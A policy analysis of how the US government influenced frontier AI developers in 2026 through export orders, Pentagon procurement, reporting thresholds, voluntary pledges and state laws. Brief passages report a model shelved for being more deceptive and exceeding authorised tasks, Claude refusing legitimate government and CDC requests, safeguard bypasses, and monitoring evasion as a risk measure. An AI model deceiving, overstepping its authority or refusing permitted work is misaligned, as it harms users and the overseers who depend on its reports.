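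The letter cited two legal provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis. But it is hard to see why a risk from Chinese or Russian military intelligence would justify barring a Canadian accountant from using the models. Mayer Brown calls the worldwide licence requirement unprecedented.

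The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It is not limited to particular countries, so it suits a worldwide order better, but the same section also calls for public notice and the involvement of other agencies. On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. The question was one of 12 in Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kessler told Congress in July that "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off from other departments that licence decisions do. He was describing such letters in general, so his statement does not settle whether the interim-controls provision required more.

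The order also relied on the deemed export rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if an engineer in Chicago shows a Canadian colleague controlled chip designs, the law treats the designs as exported to Canada. An export order could therefore apply to Anthropic's foreign employees in San Francisco.

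### Does a user receive the technology?

The government's legal case is weakest on whether using Fable 5 counts as a "release" of the model. A user gets answers but never sees the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call that a release. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security itself said that potential access to technology was not enough to count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

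The bureau had also treated online software as a service in three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that using software remotely was not an export if the user did not receive the underlying technology or source code. Businesses relied on these opinions, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

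The law fits model weights much better, because they are the technology itself. Giving them to a foreign employee probably counts as a release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls. But a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary customers, because the weights stay with the developer. It could also keep foreign researchers at Anthropic from fixing the weakness that worried the government.

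### The government's best reply

The government could argue that the model's answers are exports. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user such information, the user would have received controlled technology even though the model's weights were not transferred. Officials could not check every answer in advance, so they might justifiably block all foreign access until they trusted the safeguards.

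Rozenshtein thinks this makes the government's authority plausible, but says a complete ban would depend on whether the safeguards really were inadequate. The Harvard Law Review essay also objects that the letter imposed controls on the models themselves and did not identify any answers or controlled items, so the government would be defending the letter with an argument that does not appear in it.

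It could also point to distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this to its models. Access can therefore transfer some of a model's abilities without its weights. But under export law, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is also a laborious way to recover something the user has not been given.

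The argument about answers is the stronger of the two. It could support controls on particular kinds of help with hacking, but it is much less convincing as a basis for an order that stopped a foreign student from using Fable 5 to edit an essay.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, asking the judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). In the case, *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, the company argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later, and no ruling had become public by early December. A judge might now decide that there is nothing left to rule on, though Legion could reply that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls. The department can still threaten other companies with the same kind of order, because no court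 is known to have decided whether online access to a model is an export.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 about a month before its planned launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Lutnick on June 24. Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. By the next day, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to limit the release to approved partners.

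A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The administration also wanted time to set up the voluntary testing scheme in Trump's June 2 order. No public account mentions a specific weakness in the model's safeguards like the one Amazon found in Fable 5.

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26. It had expected to stagger the release, but not to start with only about 20 partners and have the government approve each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI went along with the government's request but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

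The largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, made its strongest gains in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's own tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. OpenAI therefore rated it below its "Critical" level for cyber risk. The company had also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal bypasses.

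The Center then tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official denied that the government had approved the launch and said companies alone decide when to release their models. That is true under the June 2 order, which rules out compulsory licensing, but it poorly describes a launch in which the government approved every customer. A week earlier, Lutnick had said his department worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

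OpenAI could legally have refused, but the government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, and OpenAI's next model was reportedly about as capable as those. Kessler made the threat clearer in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

### How much did the experts matter?

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
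|---|---|---|
| Government's action | Licence requirement on June 12 | Request by June 25 |
| Status of the model | Fable 5 had been public for three days | Not yet public |
| Reported reason | A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards | Strong hacking abilities |
| Main officials | Lutnick and Bessent | Lutnick and two White House offices |
| The Center's part | Apparently tested a model before the order, and later tested old and new safeguards | Tested the model during the delay |
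| Return or public release | July 1 for Fable 5 | July 9 |

Transformer describes the Center as only peripherally involved in both cases, which seems right for the decisions to intervene. Officials acted in a hurry on Fable 5 after calls from business leaders, and two White House offices asked for the GPT-5.6 delay before the Center had finished its work.

Expert assessment seems to have mattered more once the restrictions were in place. Anthropic's staff worked with the government on a specific fix, and the Center tested it. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He had good reason to praise officials who could delay his next model, and the article does not specify the changes. Still,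 his account suggests that the government prompted changes as well as a delay.

The process was better for GPT-5.6 because the experts did their work before the public started to rely on the model. But the government had also been able to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. It raised no objection and later learned of the weakness from Amazon. Early access was not enough without an agreed way to decide whether the company should release the model.

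More of the British testers' work is public. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by the Center. The Center may have reported weaknesses privately, but outsiders cannot judge that work.

### Ample power, poor explanations

These cases show that the US government can quickly stop an American company's frontier model without needing a stake in the company. One letter took Anthropic's best models offline in less than five hours, when investors valued the company at $965 billion. OpenAI then accepted restrictions without receiving an order.

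This was far quicker than the campaign to slow the spread of encryption, because Anthropic could switch off a model that customers reached online. The government would have had less success with a model whose weights were already published, a foreign developer, or an American developer that kept its model running while fighting the order in court. Even with Anthropic, the cost of a long shutdown soon gave senior officials a reason to settle.

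Officials' use of that power deserves less trust. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no trusted, standard process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models, and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove a product with a huge number of users, then sent a letter that did not explain what was wrong.

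Officials may have known more than they said. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, which would be a much more serious concern than the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic says officials never raised it. If officials had such evidence, they could have briefed the company in secret and asked it to cut off the group before shutting out everyone else. Even if secret evidence prompted the government to act, it would not explain why the government chose such a broad measure.

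Outsiders also cannot tell whether the government treated the two companies fairly. OpenAI received a request for a model of supposedly similar capability, while Anthropic received an order. The difference may have innocent explanations, since OpenAI had not yet released its model to the public and agreed to wait, whereas officials say Anthropic refused to withdraw or fix Fable 5. But Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, and in August a judge ruled that the Pentagon's measures against the company were illegal (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). No public evidence shows that this dispute caused the export order, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls after 18 days, which makes it less likely that the order was simply retaliation.

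Funding the models would not obviously have prevented any of this. The government had early access to both models and expert staff who could test them, but there was no published standard for which results would justify a delay or a ban. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could set technical thresholds and publish a formal control based on them, so that every developer would know what to expect. When members of Congress asked Kessler in July about putting more effort into rules, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

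## Buying AI as a source of influence

In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit that American companies shipped. It has never been the only buyer of frontier AI, but a government can be an important customer even when it accounts for a small share of a company's sales. In early 2026 the Pentagon tested its influence over a developer when it tried to make Anthropic drop two restrictions on the use of its Claude models.

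### What a government buyer can ask for

A government that buys AI can set contract conditions that no law imposes. On January 9, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Developers could refuse the clause, but they would lose the department's business.

A company must meet security standards before it can sell the government anything sensitive. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). In June 2025, Claude received the highest level of cloud security approval for unclassified government data. Vetting lets officials see inside a company and gives them some say over how it protects its systems, which is part of what Buchanan and Collins want.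 But it mostly concerns the people, sites and services the government will use, so a company could pass and still guard its next model badly.

Approved-supplier lists determine which products agencies can order easily. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the government, arranged for agencies to get Claude for a year for $1 each. OpenAI made a similar offer. At that price, the companies must have wanted something besides revenue, such as getting officials used to their products.

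For new technology the Pentagon often uses an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most of the ordinary contracting rules. The two sides can negotiate who owns the results, what records the company must keep and how it will be paid. If a prototype works, the Pentagon can often go on to buy it in quantity without holding another competition. These agreements attract companies that would never set up the accounting systems a traditional defence contractor needs. But officials give up some standard protections, including certain rights to inspect a company's costs, unless they bargain for them.

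### What $200 million is worth to a developer

The Pentagon signed agreements of this kind, each worth up to $200 million, with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. In December it opened GenAI.mil, an internal website where military and civilian staff can use commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. It later made deals to add models from xAI and OpenAI.

Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year. Press reports in July 2025 put the company's annualized revenue at about $4 billion.

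$100 million ÷ $4 billion = 2.5%

By February 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, which cut the share to about 0.7%.

Even these percentages are probably too high, because a ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under an agreement, and the Pentagon commits the money in stages. When it announced OpenAI's $200 million agreement, it committed about $2 million, or 1% of the ceiling.

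However, the ratio can greatly understate the government's influence. Defence contractors build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon, and many also buy it for their own work. Other customers may also take the government's opinion of a supplier seriously. Anthropic told Judge Lin that a full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the possible loss was at least 20 times the most the Pentagon could have paid it in a year. Anthropic was trying to prove harm in a lawsuit, so its estimate is probably high, but more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns after the Pentagon turned against it.

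### Two restrictions and a deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could pick a target and fire without a human decision.

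In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language from December until early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

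The argument also became public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's demand for safety test results, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. As Lin later noted, the two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the company is both essential and a danger to national security.

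Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then issued a broader order that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the order would have covered Amazon, a military contractor that is also one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers of computing power.

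OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater".

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they never signed it.

### Why the Pentagon refused the terms

The Pentagon held that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how the armed forces use a tool, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. An officer in the middle of an operation might not have time to call.

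He was also worried by an incident during an overseas operation, when an Anthropic executive commented to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers and questioned the use of Claude. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that military planners face real uncertainty if a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer, who works at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

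The Pentagon's best argument is that a restriction may be built into the model as well as written in the contract, because Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of values and refuse some requests. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the judges who sided with the Pentagon pointed out that Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once. A commander cannot predict every situation in which it might refuse again.

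### Why Anthropic kept them

Anthropic said its restrictions came from knowing how its models behave. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. It also argued that existing law was written before AI could analyse so much information about Americans at once, so requiring surveillance to be lawful did not protect them enough.

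Anthropic denied wanting control over military operations. Its restrictions on military use were purely contractual, and it could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude or switch off a model it had delivered. The Pentagon could have bought from another company. Anthropic believed officials had used a power meant for use against saboteurs to punish it for criticising them.

Both sides are partly right about control. Anthropic could not interfere with a model already running on the Pentagon's systems, but its training had shaped what that model would refuse, and it would also train the replacement. The same is true of every other developer, and government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A developer's influence through training is therefore a much better reason for careful testing, or a change of supplier, than for singling out Anthropic as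 a security risk.

### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had issued designations under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. Lin temporarily blocked the first designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors on March 26. On April 8, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a war.

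The final rulings came a month apart.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it needed one beforehand | Yes, it got one afterwards |
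| Result | Against the designation and both wider bans | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain stands |

The difference in wording explains some of the disagreement. Lin applied a law about an adversary who might sabotage or "subvert" a system, and she found no reason to think Anthropic would do either. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on its terms.

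The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, decided that manipulation needs no bad motive. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes their view that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant people who deliberately subvert a system by deception. CCIA warns that the government could now treat a contractor as a security risk because of an openly negotiated licence term.

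The courts' disagreement over retaliation has less to do with the wording. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin was more struck by how officials behaved. They had raised no supply-chain concern in two years of working with the company, and their whole justification was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after the public announcements. In it, he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael was also the official negotiating the contract, although the Pentagon's rules required the risk assessment to come from its intelligence under secretary.

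Lin's argument is stronger on this point. Michael's email and the government's talks with Anthropic about Mythos that April are both difficult to explain if he thought the company might sabotage its models. But the Pentagon had a practical problem that ending its own contract would not have solved, since other contractors could still have put Claude into military systems. Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could deal with subcontractors, and noted that Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memo.

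### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the Washington case, and Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

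The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Lin's ruling went against the government-wide ban and the order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, but it does not require any agency to buy from the company. Even before the ruling, the Justice Department had told her that military contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Some contractors may still give up Claude. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers at Blank Rome for Law360, suggests that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

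### Who had leverage over whom?

The Pentagon got some of what it wanted by bargaining. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use and had already built models for national security customers. Punishing the company does not seem to have gained the Pentagon anything more, and the two remaining restrictions were still in dispute when the appeals court ruled seven months later.

Anthropic could refuse because the Pentagon provided so little of its revenue. The designation was a much bigger threat than losing the contract. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation has cost it billions in business. Yet by June investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Lin's order in March had limited the damage, so nobody knows how the company would have coped with the full ban. A smaller developer that sold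 mainly to military contractors might have given in within a week.

Agencies depended on Claude, which gave Anthropic some protection for a while. Trump and Hegseth both denounced the company as a threat but allowed six months to move off Claude. In April, after Lin had suspended the ban, the NSA and NASA were starting to use Mythos, according to news reports. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was still defending the designation in court. Officials evidently found it hard to do without the best available model for finding software flaws.

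That dependence had limits. The Pentagon's technology chief said that by September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to finish by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Replacing a major supplier therefore took roughly seven months, a little longer than planned. The Pentagon could switch because several developers sell comparable models and at least one was ready to sign immediately. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, Hegseth would have had to accept its restrictions or go without the models.

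The government has since tried to reduce its suppliers' leverage. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces rely on without government approval. A company that agrees to this has less power to change its mind later. It may also have trouble fixing a dangerous fault quickly if officials are slow to approve the repair.

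Harsh treatment of one supplier can make the others more obedient, but it can also discourage companies from selling to the Pentagon at all. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. A developer with plenty of commercial customers could stay away, as Intel did when it kept out of the Pentagon's chip programme in 1979.

Buying AI also gives a government little influence over what developers do for everyone else. The Pentagon's demands concerned its own use of Claude and would not have changed how Anthropic trained its public models or when it released them. The export order in June, by contrast, took two models off the market the same day. A government buyer may also want less caution than the developer does. The Pentagon was asking Anthropic to remove restrictions that Anthropic considered necessary for safety.

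### Do officials learn by using AI?

Buchanan wants the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI early. People who rely on a model every day learn which tasks it does well and how it fails, and they will probably notice when a new version is much better. Daily use reveals much less about how the developer trained the model or what it will build next.

The court records contain some evidence of such learning. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude was refusing some of its requests. The agency had been using the standard commercial model, whose safeguards were not designed for professionals who study dangerous diseases, and Anthropic worked with it on a fix. Officials learned from this that two versions of the same model can behave very differently. Each new Claude model also had to pass tests by the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers, who gave it realistic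 tasks and compared its answers with those of people and other models. Replacing Claude must have taught the staff involved a lot about how rival models handle the same work.

That knowledge may not have reached the people in charge. After the Pentagon had used Claude for well over a year, Michael warned in his March memo that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it did not have the access to do this, and the government did not rebut it. By the summer, the government's lawyers had stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

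Lin took the changing explanations as a sign that officials had invented their reasons afterwards. If she is right, the memo is poor evidence of what they understood. If Michael, the Pentagon's senior technology official, did believe what he wrote, he was wrong about a basic fact that the engineers running Claude on the Pentagon's systems could have told him.

Government lawyers argued more broadly that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, Huamani reports. Judge Rao made a similar point at the appeal hearing in May, calling Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The lawyers had reason to stress this limit, since it helped their case. But the Pentagon was already testing these models before using them, and the official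 record behind the designation contains no discussion of why those tests were not enough.

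## Voluntary pledges, statutes and outside auditors

A funder can require information and control through a contract, but a government that didn't fund a technology needs a law or a voluntary pledge to get them. For about fifteen months, the United States government got some of this information through a presidential order.

### Reports on the largest training runs

President Biden's AI order of October 30, 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on any model they were training, or planning to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests found. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

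Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical top speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. Running at 40% of that speed, a cluster would need about 29 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, enough to make a model reportable. Officials would therefore know who owned machines capable of such a run.

Developers know roughly how much computing power a training run will take before it starts, but they can only test the model's abilities afterwards. A threshold based on computing power could therefore give officials the early notice a funder would have had, though it did not let them stop the run.

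The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Congress had never written the reporting duty into law, so Trump could end it without Congress.

### Most new Claude models fall below the threshold

When Biden signed the order, no known model had reached 10²⁶ operations. Three years later, a frontier developer could often stay below that figure. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These totals include the second round of training, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

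Under Biden's rule, then, Anthropic could have left most of its 2026 models out of its reports. The rule might still have covered Mythos and Fable, the models that alarmed officials most. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that a claim about "most" models doesn't rule out these two having used more compute, and he guesses that they did.

Even so, equally capable models would soon fall below the threshold. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3×10²⁶ operations to train and that training methods have since become about three times as efficient.

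3×10²⁶ ÷ 3 = 10²⁶

A developer could then match Fable 5 with a training run right at the threshold. The order let the Commerce Department change the threshold, but a lower one would also have covered more models that posed little danger.

Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on "pretraining loss". This measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first round of training has a similar weakness, because it misses gains from the second round. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149.

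Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models is done by AI. Such a rule would be harder for developers to avoid, but also harder to enforce, because someone has to run the tests.

Another solution, proposed by Dean Ball, is to cover the company whatever the size of its latest model. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, did part of this by basing coverage on how much a developer spends on AI research, according to a sponsor quoted in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). An agency can check spending more easily than operations, and a frontier developer would find spending much harder to keep low.

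### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has relied mostly on promises. On September 29, 2026, the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met with the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, gives the dates they agreed on.

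| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for controls that, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance |

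*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the Accord provides no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, and its own directors review whether it has complied. Reuters mentions no duty to send the auditor's findings to the government.

The dates are still useful because a promise with a deadline is much easier to check than a general promise to be careful. In January, a reporter or a member of Congress can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one will have to explain why.

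The administration could punish a company in other ways. After June's export order against Anthropic, a company might hire an auditor just to avoid a quarrel. But that pressure depends on what officials want at the time, and they disagree. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the task force's job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

Two weeks before the Accord, campaign groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits.

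### OpenAI holds back a model

Companies sometimes restrain themselves. On September 28, the day before the Accord, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. No federal law required OpenAI to delay the release.

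This is better evidence of self-restraint than a company publishing an embarrassing test result, because OpenAI gave up sales of a new flagship model. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the delay lasted about six weeks at most. Customers could use its older models in the meantime.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since few businesses want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. A model that worked well for ordinary customers but could help a terrorist make a pathogen would be a harder test of the company's restraint. Because OpenAI set the standard and ran the tests, outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short, or whether the company would have accepted the same result if a rival had been further ahead.

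Anthropic may have made a bigger sacrifice. Nesov mentions a training run that the company has put off until January 2027 as a voluntary step towards slower AI development. Unlike delaying a release, delaying training also keeps the company from using the model internally. But no outsider has confirmed when the run would otherwise have started.

### Demands from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, can demand information from unwilling companies. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the commission had confirmed issuing subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies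 had received similar demands.

The commission needed no new law to investigate because it has long had the power to look into unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company refuses its demands, it can ask a court to enforce them. Unlike a developer that lends the Center a model, a company under investigation cannot simply stop cooperating. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

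The FTC's lawyers can find out whether a company hid an accident from its customers, but they are less well placed to judge whether the company's next model could hack into a power station. A year-long investigation would also come too late to affect that model's release.

*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman co-leads the AI task force with the director of national intelligence. He is therefore asking Anthropic and OpenAI for voluntary promises while his agency investigates them. His dual role could give the Accord some force, because a company that advertised its compliance without hiring an auditor might be deceiving its customers. It also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible, since a weak promise, such as one to "aim to" hold a meeting, is very hard to break.

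### What California and New York require

California requires some of what the federal government only requests. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report such dangers.

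SB 53 also covers models that companies have not released. Large developers must regularly send California's emergency office a summary of any catastrophic risks they have identified from using their own frontier models internally. Federal testers can request this information but cannot require it.

But the Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. It can receive a company's report even if no one on its staff can judge whether the reasoning is sound, and it can't block a model. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every 38 minutes at the $14 billion annual revenue rate it reported in February 2026.

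SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so Kaplan's disclosure matters in California too. Anthropic must still follow the law if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but some duties, such as publishing a report with each new frontier model, would not cover its smaller models. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance worldwide.

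New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and sets up an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both laws are milder than an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the controversy over that bill led state legislators to focus more on transparency and less on making developers pay for harm. The laws therefore give the states some information about frontier AI but very little control over it.

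### Attempts to override the states

Federal law can override state law, and since 2025 many Republicans have wanted it to do so for AI. They argue that a developer shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules. In 2025 the House voted to block most state AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. In December that year, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order can't repeal those laws by itself.

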